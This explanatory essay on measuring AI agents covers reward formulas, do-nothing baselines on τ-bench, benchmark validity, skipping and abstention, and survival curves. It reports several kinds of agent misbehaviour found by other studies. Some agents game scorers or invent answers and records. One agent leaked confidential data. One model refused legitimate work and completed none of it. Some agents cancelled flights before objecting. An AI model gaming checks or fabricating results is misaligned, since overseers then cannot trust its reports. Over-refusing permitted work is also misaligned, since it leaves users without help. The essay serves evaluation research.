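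The reward formula can determine how much an agent does. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained agents on jobs made up of several subtasks and compared three rewards. Recall is the share of subtasks solved, and precision is the number solved divided by the number of tool calls. The third reward, F1, combines the two and simplifies to $2s/(n+c)$, where $n$ is the number of subtasks, $s$ the number solved and $c$ the number of tool calls. These invented agents each face a job with five subtasks.

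| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 1 subtask with 1 call | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Solves all 5 with 6 calls | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Solves all 5 with 50 calls | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The agent that solves only one of the five subtasks gets the highest precision score. When Tian and colleagues trained on precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply, and it rose steeply when they trained on recall alone. Both runs eventually collapsed, while training with F1 remained stable. F1 still ranks the agent that solves one subtask above the one that solves all five with 50 calls.

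Rewards with different formulas also have different scales. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The first reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second gave partial credit for shared words. The third did the same but was at least 0.1 for any answer in the right format, even if it shared no words with the reference. The table shows the peaks each reward reached during training with the same random seed.

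| Reward | Highest training reward | Highest rate of exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit with the 0.1 floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |
| Partial credit | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Exact match only | 0.216 | 21.6% |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest peak rate of exact answers, because the floor gives some reward to well-formed wrong answers. If an agent gave 20 percent exact answers and the rest were well-formed but completely wrong, its average reward would be 0.20 under exact match and 0.28 with the floor. The reward scales already differed at the first measurement, when all three runs gave about 4.5 to 4.8 percent exact answers but had rewards of 0.113, 0.072 and 0.045, in the order of the table.

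This doesn't make the floor a bad reward for training. The peak rates differ by only 1.4 points, and the floor did at least as well as the other rewards on separate test questions. Across three seeds, with at most 180 training steps, the best checkpoints averaged 30.7 percent exact answers with the floor, 30.5 with plain partial credit and 27.1 with exact match only. Agents trained with different reward formulas can't be ranked by their training rewards.

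These agents also did less as they improved. In the longest run with plain partial credit, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, while exact answers on the test questions rose from 9.2 percent before training to 35.2 percent. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the limit on episode length caused the drop in searches, since an agent that reaches the limit before answering gets no reward. Learning to finish in time is a real improvement. But in seven of their nine runs, checkpoints that searched more tended to score higher on the test questions, so searching less probably didn't make the agents more accurate.

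### A flat reward with more tasks within reach

Training can also expand what an agent can solve while its average reward stays flat. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to $T$ rounds of interaction, such as searches. Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a language model for 1,000 steps on 200 questions. Over the last 150 steps, the average reward per batch showed no upward trend. Yet on 100 test questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, the share the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0.78 to 0.81.

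The two results are compatible. Suppose the agent's chance of solving a question rises from zero to 5 percent per attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is then $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96 percent. If this happened on three questions out of 100, the share of questions solved within 64 attempts would rise by almost 3 percentage points, but the average reward would rise by only 0.0015, which is too small to see on a learning curve.

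The curve was also too noisy to show much larger gains. Each batch contained only two questions, with eight attempts at each, and batch rewards ranged from 0 to 0.94. If their standard deviation was about 0.25, the difference between the average of the first 75 batches and that of the last 75 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so an improvement of several points could easily look like a plateau.

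But a rise from 0.78 to 0.81 is very weak evidence that the agent improved, because it amounts to only three questions. Even if the later checkpoint solved three new questions and lost none, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. Questions the agent can barely solve can also switch between solved and unsolved without any learning. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt, it will solve that question at least once in about 47 percent of tests with 64 attempts.

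The other categories indicate how noisy the success rates are. Between the same two checkpoints, success rose from 0.83 to 0.86 on questions that need two independent searches and fell from 0.85 to 0.84 on mathematics problems, which allowed no searches and were not part of the training. The original model and the fully trained one each solved three mathematics problems that the other missed. Changes of this size therefore appear even where Zhai and colleagues expected no effect.

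The comparison with the original model is only slightly stronger. On the questions with dependent searches, the fully trained agent solved five that the original never solved in 64 attempts, and failed on one that the original had solved. Its success rate on a single attempt was slightly lower, at 33.5 percent compared with 36.3 percent. If the gain is real, it helps only users who can make many attempts and recognize a right answer.

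## How agent benchmarks score doing nothing

Most agent benchmarks, like outcome-only training rewards, score only the result of a run, not the steps that led to it. In some tasks the correct result is no change, so an agent can pass them without doing anything. Testing a do-nothing agent, which returns immediately without acting, shows how much of a benchmark's score an agent can earn this way.

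### When the right outcome is no change

τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and can look up and change records in a database. It also has a written policy to follow, such as an airline's rules on refunds. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a reference copy and, for some tasks, searches the agent's messages for required text. Write $D_0$ for the database at the start, $D_T$ for the database at the end and $D^*$ for the reference copy. Then

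$$\text{pass} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_T = D^* \text{ and the messages contain all required text,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ignoring the steps is reasonable because an agent can reach the right booking by many routes. But when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking, see that the policy forbids a refund, and decline. The database should stay as it was, so $D^* = D_0$, and the task has no required text. An agent that never looks anything up and never answers the customer therefore also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged.

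In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 6 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks and 38 percent of its airline tasks, compared with 35 percent of airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. Kang (2025), a coauthor of the paper, said in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that doing nothing also beats o3-mini. An agent that sends the customer the entire database does slightly better, passing 40 percent of airline tasks and 9.6 percent of retail tasks. A few tasks require only a short piece of text, such as "4", which a full copy of the database is sure to contain.

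Repeating the test doesn't expose the do-nothing agent. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all $k$ separate attempts, which is meant to reveal unreliable agents. GPT-4o's pass^k on retail tasks drops from about 61 percent at $k = 1$ to about 25 percent at $k = 8$. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way in every attempt, so its airline score is 38 percent for any $k$.

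Models stronger than GPT-4o have also scored below 38 percent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks, and at least seven scored below that level. The table shows what some of these scores imply, assuming that the do-nothing agent would pass the same 19 tasks on the leaderboard.

| Agent | Score | Tasks passed | Failures among the 19 no-change tasks | Passes among the other 31 |
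|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 27 | 0 to 19 | 8 to 27 |
| Do-nothing agent | 38% | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 30% | 15 | 4 to 19 | 0 to 15 |
| o3 Medium | 20% | 10 | 9 to 19 | 0 to 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 5 | 14 to 19 | 0 to 5 |

GPT-5 passed 15 tasks, so it failed at least four of the 19 that need no action. Unless it crashes, an agent can fail such a task only by changing the database when the reference copy is unchanged. A score below the do-nothing agent's is therefore evidence of unwanted changes, and an airline would probably prefer an agent that did nothing to one that gave refunds against the rules.

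The overall score is a much weaker measure of useful work. Claude Opus 4.1 passed somewhere between 8 and 27 of the 31 tasks that require the agent to do something, or 26 to 87 percent. Separate scores for these tasks and for those that require nothing would give the exact number.

Some of the failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops the rest because their answer keys or specifications were faulty. Some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed.

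### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues name two conditions a benchmark has to meet. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means a pass from the scorer shows that the agent solved the task.

$$\text{ability} \;\overset{\text{task validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\; \text{task solved} \;\overset{\text{outcome validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow}\; \text{pass}$$

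SWE-bench, a software benchmark that asks agents to fix real bugs and runs tests on the result, is a clear example of poor outcome validity. One bug concerned how the plotting library seaborn fits a curve when some data are missing. The test used only data in which both coordinates were missing from the same rows. An agent's patch removed missing values from each coordinate separately and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, although it would fail whenever only one coordinate was missing.

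The refund task is harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench's flaw to illustrate task validity in their introduction but list it under outcome validity in their findings. If solving the task only requires leaving the database unchanged, the do-nothing agent solves it without being able to read ticket rules, so task validity fails. But if the agent has to check the booking and decline the refund, then doing nothing doesn't solve the task, and outcome validity fails because the scorer passes the agent anyway.

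The classification matters because correcting the outcome check would not fix the problem with task validity. If the scorer required a message declining the refund, the silent agent would fail, but an agent that sent every customer the same refusal would still pass all these tasks without reading the rules.

In other benchmarks, an empty run earns points because the scorer checks form instead of content. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records page by page and submits a cleaned set. The original scorer checked the layout of the submission and the agent's report about it, but never compared the records with the correct ones. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

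Such faults are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used a language model to judge tasks whose right answer is "N/A", and the judge marked an empty reply as correct. Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no resources and would have revealed several of these problems, but only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, had published a score for any trivial agent, in its case a plain search engine.

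### Did later versions fix the problem?

Zhu and colleagues released their own patch for τ-bench. According to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the patch stops an agent that does nothing from scoring as high as 38 percent. It is unclear whether Sierra adopted it.

The flaw was still there in 2026, at least in the retail tasks. Zhang and colleagues put an empty run through τ-bench's official scorer, and the run passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4.3 percent, slightly below the 6 percent that Zhu and colleagues found. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted what a successful run wrote to the database, the scorer gave it zero. The scorer therefore penalizes wrong changes, but on these five tasks it gives a considered refusal and an empty run the same score.

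Sierra has since released τ²-bench and τ³-bench. τ²-bench scores airline and retail tasks in much the same way as before. *Divergent Paths* (2026) and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) both report that a run succeeds when the final database and the required messages match the specification, so an agent that does nothing would still pass a task that requires neither a database change nor a message.

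Whether a silent agent passes may depend on a third kind of check, a written statement of what the agent should do. The documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, includes a τ²-bench task with no required actions or messages, only a statement that the agent should refuse to go ahead with a cancellation. A silent agent should fail if a judge applies that statement and the result counts towards the score, but it passes if the statement is only a note. The documentation doesn't specify which is the case.

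For τ³-bench, Sierra Research's *τ-Bench* lists more than 75 corrected tasks. The corrections removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, adds that the company tightened the evaluation criteria in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Tighter criteria might have closed the gap, but neither document mentions empty runs. No one appears to have published a test of a do-nothing agent on τ²-bench or τ³-bench, although anyone with the software could run one in minutes.

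### Skipping half of 100 tasks

τ-bench gives full marks for inaction on certain tasks. On most other benchmarks a skipped task earns nothing, and the effect of skipping on the score depends on what the evaluator divides by and on what a wrong attempt costs.

Suppose two agents receive the same 100 tasks. Agent A tries all of them and solves 60. Agent B skips 50, tries the other 50 and solves 45.

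| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100 | 50 |
| Solved | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Solved, as a share of tasks assigned | 60% | 45% |
| Solved, as a share of tasks attempted | 60% | 90% |

Agent A completes a larger share of the tasks it is assigned, while Agent B completes a larger share of the tasks it attempts. Both figures are correct, but an agent can easily inflate the second by skipping tasks it might fail. If Agent B tried only the one task it was surest of, it could score 100 percent and leave 99 tasks undone. The completion rate is the attempt rate times the success rate on attempted tasks, here $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, so readers can convert one figure into the other if a report also gives the attempt rate.

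The completion rate has its own weakness, because it ignores the harm that wrong attempts can do. Let a solved task be worth 1, a skipped task 0, and a wrong attempt $-c$. Then

$$\text{A} = 60 - 40c, \qquad \text{B} = 45 - 5c,$$

and the two are equal when $35c = 15$, or $c = 3/7 \approx 0.43$.

| Penalty for a wrong attempt | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 43.75 |
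| 3/7 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |

Agent A is the better choice if the harm from seven wrong attempts is smaller than the benefit of three more solved tasks. That might be true of draft replies that a person checks before sending, since a bad draft wastes a minute, but it is unlikely to be true of bank transfers.

The same penalty tells an agent when to attempt a task. If its chance of success is $p$, an attempt is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is more than a skip when

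$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

At $c = 3/7$ the threshold is 30 percent, which matches Agent A's success rate on its extra attempts, since it makes 50 more attempts than Agent B and solves 15 more tasks. At $c = 1$ an agent should try only tasks on which its chance of success is above 50 percent, and at $c = 3$ only those on which it is above 75 percent.

### When a skip counts as an error

Many benchmarks give a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same mark, usually zero. This rewards guessing, which is the reverse of τ-bench's fault. If Agent B guessed on the 50 tasks it had skipped and was right one time in five, its completion rate would rise from 45 to 55 percent, but it would also produce 40 more wrong results. With a penalty of 3/7 for each wrong answer, the same guesses would lower its score from 42.9 to 35.7.

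A penalty for wrong answers doesn't discourage guessing if skipping gets the same penalty. If a correct answer scores 1, the penalty is $c$, and the agent answers correctly with probability $p$, then attempting has a higher expected score than skipping whenever $p - c(1-p) > -c$, which is true for every $p$ above zero. The scoring gives an agent a reason to skip only if a wrong answer scores lower than a skip.

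Training on such a score may leave a lasting habit. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that the available documents couldn't answer. Every agent made up answers to a large share of them when using an ordinary search tool, which returned irrelevant passages. When the researchers had the tool refuse instead, the average share of these questions that Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer rose from 24.4 to 83.7 percent, and the share of wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 percent.

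Search-R1 hardly reacted to the tool's refusals. It declined in fewer than 1 percent of episodes, and 94 percent of its answers were still wrong. Its training had rewarded exact matches with a reference answer and never rewarded "unknown". That is a plausible cause, but not the only possible one, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also ignored most of the refusals, declining only 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent before. An instruction in the prompt raised these two models' share to 17.3 percent. For the three agents that did respond to the tool, the prompt alone had much less effect than the refusals. How often an agent says "unknown" therefore depends a good deal on how it learns that an answer is missing, and results from one test setup may not predict its behaviour in another.

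### Telling restraint from inactivity

Doing nothing can also make an agent look safe. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces with email, calendars and chat. Without extra guidance, every agent had an unsafe action rate of zero except GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex software, which had a rate of 5.5 percent. It forwarded confidential data to outside clients and removed protected users from a chat service. A review of 2,347 runs showed that most agents couldn't find their tools. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that refused on principle, but it also refused the legitimate parts of the work and completed no tasks. The safety score alone doesn't distinguish it from the agents that couldn't find their tools.

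A benchmark can separate judgement from inactivity by giving each agent two versions of a task, one where it should act and one where it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs. The versions differ in one detail of the instruction, tools or environment, such as a missing piece of information or two contradictory records. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the version where it should and abstains in the other.

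An agent that always acts scores zero on pairs, and so does one that always refuses, though always refusing would still earn credit under a stricter τ-bench scorer. An agent that acts at random with probability $a$, regardless of content, passes a pair with probability $a(1-a)$, which is at most 1/4. To abstain, an agent must refuse openly or ask for clarification, so an agent that does nothing fails both versions.

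For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, a language model judges its final message, and the two must agree. This catches agents that act before raising an objection. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some models cancelled the flight, then found that no suitable seat existed and reported the problem, which left the customer without a flight. A judge that read only the final message might have mistaken this for a proper refusal.

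Among 17 models from before the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 59.5 percent, and 13 models passed less than half. These figures look worse than ordinary success rates partly because an agent must decide correctly on both versions of a task to pass a pair. An agent that got 77 percent of each version right would pass about 59 percent of pairs if its errors on the two versions were independent. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so a better completion rate gives little reason to expect better restraint. The results call for some caution because each model ran each task only once and because, for the half of the pairs that ask only for information, the verdict depends entirely on the language model judge.

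### Tasks that no agent could pass

An agent may be right to skip a task because the task is impossible. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks can't be passed, even a perfect agent's curve flattens at 95 percent, and its developers may look for a missing skill when the cause is the impossible tasks. An agent that recognizes those tasks and skips them immediately scores zero on them, the same as an agent that works on them for hours.

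Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, looked for such tasks in the records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Of 639 tasks, 125 had no honest pass from any agent. The researchers checked whether the task author's solution passed, whether technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures, and whether the only way to pass was to trick the scorer.

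| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Valid and unsolved, as far as the evidence goes | 78 |
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns account for most failures | 8 |
| An agent can pass only by tricking the scorer | 4 |
| Too little evidence that the task can be solved | 21 |

All 125 tasks look the same on a leaderboard. Agents failed one of them, iron-codex, in all 33 attempts, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, although the task author's solution passes. Another task, pipeline-tied-weights, also has a zero success rate, but all 18 attempts broke down for technical reasons before the agent did any real work.

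Even the 78 tasks have not been proven hard. For 53 of them, the task author's solution had run only once. A single pass shows only that the scorer accepts one correct answer, and it might still reject others. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also ran an empty solution as a control, to check that the scorer rejected it. On 19 airline tasks, τ-bench's scorer would have accepted the empty solution.

Faulty tasks also limited scores on the previous version of the benchmark. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) published corrections to 28 of its 89 tasks. In nine cases, online files or services had changed since the developers built the task. In eight, the time or hardware limits were too tight for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as one that asked for a PostgreSQL query when the tests expected the output of Spark SQL. After the corrections, no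 task remained unsolved. An agent that had been stuck on these tasks would have scored higher without any further training.

### Wrong failures and unearned passes

Scorers also reject correct work on tasks that can be done. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. They judged that 23 of them, or 15.3 percent, were wrongly scored. In 16 the agent had done the task but the scorer didn't recognize it, and in the other 7 the task was broken. One WebArena agent correctly listed five recommended books and was still marked as failing. One desktop task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

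If the same rates applied to an agent that passed 60 of 100 tasks, about 4 of its 40 failures would be successes and about 2 would be broken tasks, so its real success rate would be about 64 out of 98. This estimate is rough, because the true share of wrongly scored failures could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 22 percent, and in the sample it varied between benchmarks from none to more than a fifth. The estimate also doesn't correct for undeserved passes, because Dong and colleagues looked only at failures.

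In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to 84 recorded passes on long professional tasks. The saved work had to pass again when they reran the benchmark's own scorer. The agent had to have computed or read its answer instead of making it up. Its claims about the work had to be true, and the result had to stay the same over five runs. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6 percent) met all four conditions, compared with 42.2 percent of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench.

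The rest may include honest passes. A pass fails the checks if the scorer can't run again on the saved files, and an agent that honestly solves a task in four runs out of five also fails. On Terminal-Bench, unstable results were the main cause of failed checks. The checks can also miss cheating, because a number that the agent invents and has a program print looks as if the program computed it.

The check on where an answer came from is the most relevant to omitted steps. An agent can give the right final answer without doing all the work the task required, just as a training reward can reinforce a lucky diagnosis as strongly as one based on a careful interview. For example, a customer service agent may correctly refuse a refund without opening the booking. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which between 27 and 78 percent of reported successes reached the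 right final state but broke the required procedure. The range is too wide to give a typical rate, but even the low end is more than a quarter of reported successes.

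## What to measure instead

An evaluator can avoid most of the problems with averaged curves by testing saved versions of the agent on the same fixed tasks and recording what happened on each task before averaging.

### A test for saved checkpoints

The procedure has six steps.

1. Save a checkpoint at regular points in training, and switch off learning during the test.
2. Choose the tasks and the limits on steps, time and money in advance, and use the same ones for every checkpoint.
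3. Run every checkpoint on every task, several times if possible.
4. Record each run as solved, failed, skipped or cut off, along with its steps and cost.
5. Average the runs of each task first and then average across tasks, so that every task has the same weight.
6. Keep a second set of tasks for a final test of the chosen checkpoint.

The evaluator has to define a skip before looking at the results. Step counts aren't enough, because in the example with easy and hard tasks, skipping a task and solving an easy one both take one step. A workable rule might be to count a run as a skip if the agent ended it without giving an answer or using any of the tools the task requires. If the right response to a task is to refuse, an open refusal counts as solving it.

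Runs that break down for technical reasons need their own label. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, records infrastructure errors and unfinished runs separately instead of counting them as successes or failures. Leaving them out is harmless only if they are spread evenly across easy and hard tasks. In a trial run for *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), three models on free accounts reached their daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15 percent. It is safest to rerun the affected tasks.

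*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls step 5 macro averaging. The alternative, micro averaging, pools the steps from all tasks, so longer tasks get more weight.

The second set of tasks guards against picking a lucky checkpoint. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 59 percent, so reporting that score overstates the agent's ability by about 9 points.

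Tests of frozen checkpoints don't suit every purpose. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends reporting scores earned during training, because it treats continual improvement with more data as the goal.

### The easy and hard tasks again

Suppose the fixed set contains 50 of the one-step tasks and 50 of the nine-step tasks from that example, with a limit of 10 steps per task.

| Checkpoint | Reward per step | Completion rate | Hard tasks attempted | Total steps per solved task | Mean steps on solved tasks |
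|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips everything | 0 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Solves easy tasks, skips hard ones | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Solves easy tasks, fails hard ones | 0.10 | 50% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| Solves everything | 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Solves everything, hard tasks in 5 steps | 0.33 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |

Reward per step drops from 0.50 to 0.10 between the second and third checkpoints, but the agent has lost no skill. Its completion rate stays at 50 percent while its attempt rate on hard tasks jumps from 0 to 100 percent. The completion rate then rises to 100 percent as those attempts succeed. It stays there at the last checkpoint, where the whole gain is in speed.

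Total steps per solved task adds nothing to the diagnosis. Every solved task earns a reward of 1, so this column is the reciprocal of reward per step and rises where reward per step dips. It is still useful for budgeting because it includes the steps wasted on failures. But an owner deciding whether to let the agent attempt hard tasks needs to know how many extra steps each additional solved task takes. Going from the second checkpoint to the fourth takes 400 more steps and solves 50 more tasks, which is 8 steps per additional task, not 5.

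### Why steps on solved tasks mislead

The mean over solved tasks rises from 1 to 5 when the agent learns the hard tasks, because the mean now includes them. The agent has not become slower at any task.

Dividing each run's steps by a reference length doesn't remove the problem. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, does this and averages the ratio over the tasks each agent solved. If the reference lengths in the example are 1 and 5 steps, the ratio is 1.0 while the agent skips the hard tasks, 1.4 when it first solves everything, and 1.0 again at the end. An agent that solves only what it finds easy can look perfectly efficient. In the study, the agent Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while other agents had ratios of about 1.0 but tended to get stuck at dead ends, which the ratio doesn't count. For three of the agents, failed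 tasks took nearly twice as many steps as solved ones.

Including the failures creates a different bias. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a paper on robot planning, points out that a failed run can end early, so a low mean over all runs doesn't show efficiency. For the same reason, *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* does not mark its average number of steps as "lower is better".

Cutoffs distort the mean as well. Suppose a task takes an agent 5 or 15 steps with equal probability. With a limit of 10 steps, the agent solves the task half the time and averages 5 steps when it does. With a limit of 20, it always solves the task and averages 10 steps. Someone who saw only the means would think the agent had become half as fast.

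The simplest remedy is to compare two checkpoints on the tasks both solve. In the example, these are the easy tasks, and both checkpoints take one step on each. But this comparison leaves out the tasks the agent has just learned.

### Survival curves for unfinished runs

Medical researchers have long had patients whose outcomes are still unknown when a study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, which lets each patient contribute information for as long as researchers know that the event being studied, such as death, has not happened. According to *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*, the event can be any outcome with a yes or no answer, such as recovery from an infection. For an agent, it can be solving the task.

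Let $n_j$ be the number of runs that are still unsolved and under observation just before step $t_j$, and $d_j$ the number solved at that step. The estimated share still unsolved is

$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right), \qquad S(0) = 1.$$

Suppose an evaluator doesn't have the resources to let all ten runs of a checkpoint go on for 12 steps. She randomly gives five runs a limit of 4 steps and the other five a limit of 12.

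| Step | Unsolved and under observation | What happens | Estimated share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | The agent solves 4 | 1 × 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 runs reach the short limit | 0.60 |
| 6 | 3 | The agent solves 1 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 runs reach the long limit | 0.40 |

The agent solves an estimated 60 percent of tasks within 12 steps. Counting the three short runs as failures would give 5/10, or 50 percent, and leaving them out would give 5/7, or 71 percent. The Kaplan–Meier method in effect counts one of the three as a success, because one of the three comparable runs succeeded. Three runs are very little evidence, and the standard error of the estimate is about 19 percentage points. Clark and colleagues warn that the end of a survival curve is often too uncertain to interpret.

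If an agent skips a task, the run should count as unsolved until its step limit, because more time would not have helped. Suppose that, on its first step, the agent skipped one of the two tasks left at the end, where the limit was 12 steps. If the evaluator treated that run as one she had stopped at step 1, the estimate would rise from 60 to 72 percent, and an agent could raise its score by abandoning tasks. A run that ends with a wrong answer should also count as unsolved until the limit.

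The method also assumes that a cutoff carries no information about what would have happened next, which Clark and colleagues call "noninformative" censoring. Patients who drop out must be as likely to have the event later as those who stay. This holds if runs are stopped at random, but not if they are stopped because they look hopeless. Khanal and colleagues' program, for example, ended a run if the agent repeated the same tool call three times within six steps. Such runs are probably less likely to succeed than the rest, so counting them as failures is safer than treating them as censored.

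*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses random cutoffs to predict how many interactions a task will need. The method sets an upper bound for each new task, aiming for the bound to hold a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent. It then decides at random, with a known probability, whether to run the task up to the bound. If that probability is 1/4, each observed overrun counts four times to make up for those missed. The paper notes that treating every stopped run as an overrun makes the bounds too high, and ignoring stopped runs makes them too low.

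Computer scientists have faced the same problem with programs that solve logic puzzles. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) uses the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate one such program's running times, because some runs were stopped at fixed time limits before they finished. The running times clustered around several values and could have long tails, which a mean would have hidden.

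If every run has the same step limit, the survival curve is the share of runs still without the event at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) plots such curves for 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The paper also reports a restricted mean survival time (the area under the curve) of 16.47 steps, which is the average time an agent waited within the 20-step limit.

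The same area is a useful summary of how long an agent takes to solve tasks. Each unsolved task counts as the full limit, which is 10 steps in the example with easy and hard tasks. The five checkpoints in the earlier table get 10, 5.5, 5.5, 5 and 3 steps, so the summary never gets worse as the agent learns. But it depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 100 steps, the second checkpoint would get 50.5 instead of 5.5. The summary also leaves out the steps an agent spends on failed attempts, so the second and third checkpoints get the same value.

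*EMPIRIC* instead plots a rising curve that shows the share of runs that solve all their tasks within a given number of steps. A run that solves only some of its tasks never raises the curve, and the curve ends at the overall success rate, so one plot shows both speed and success.

### Splitting return into length and rate

Since return per episode is mean length times reward per step, a change in return between two agents splits into two factors:

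$$\frac{G_2}{G_1} = \frac{T_2}{T_1} \times \frac{\rho_2}{\rho_1},$$

where $G$ is mean return, $T$ is mean episode length and $\rho$ is total reward divided by total steps.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) reports all three quantities for agents that recommend short videos to simulated users. A session ends after 30 recommendations, or earlier if the user gets bored by videos with the same tags. One agent had no rule against repetition. Two others followed rules derived from a language model's explanations of user behaviour, and a fourth used the simulator's actual boredom rule.

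| Agent | Return | Session length | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.77 | 8.1 | 0.467 |
| Avoids tags from the last five videos | 6.74 | 12.3 | 0.546 |
| Avoids all tags from the session | 13.25 | 30 | 0.442 |
| Uses the actual boredom rule | 15.65 | 30 | 0.522 |

The five-video rule multiplied return by 1.79, because sessions were 1.52 times as long and reward per step was 1.17 times as high. The stricter rule multiplied return by 3.51, but reward per step fell by 5 percent, so the whole gain came from longer sessions. Corcoll and colleagues think the stricter rule probably blocked some good videos that would not have bored the user. The agent with the actual rule had equally long sessions and earned 18 percent more per recommendation.

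The split shows where a gain comes from but not whether it is desirable. Longer sessions are a success if the aim is to keep users watching. But *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that in some Atari games, agents can maximize their score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring the game's main goal. Their return would also grow because their episodes get longer.

### Solving a task every time

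A completion rate of 50 percent can describe two very different agents. One always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other solves every task half the time. The measure pass^k, the probability of solving a task in all of $k$ attempts, separates them. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$ and attempts are independent, then over $M$ tasks

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k.$$

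For three attempts, this gives 50 percent for the first agent and 12.5 percent for the second. Pass@k, the probability of at least one success, reverses the ranking, with 50 percent for the first agent and 87.5 percent for the second.

Raising the average success rate to the power $k$ doesn't give the correct rate of success on all $k$ attempts, because an agent solves some tasks more reliably than others. GPT-4o's average on τ-bench's retail tasks would predict that it succeeds on all eight attempts only 2 percent of the time. The actual figure is about 25 percent, which implies that it solves some of the tasks very reliably.

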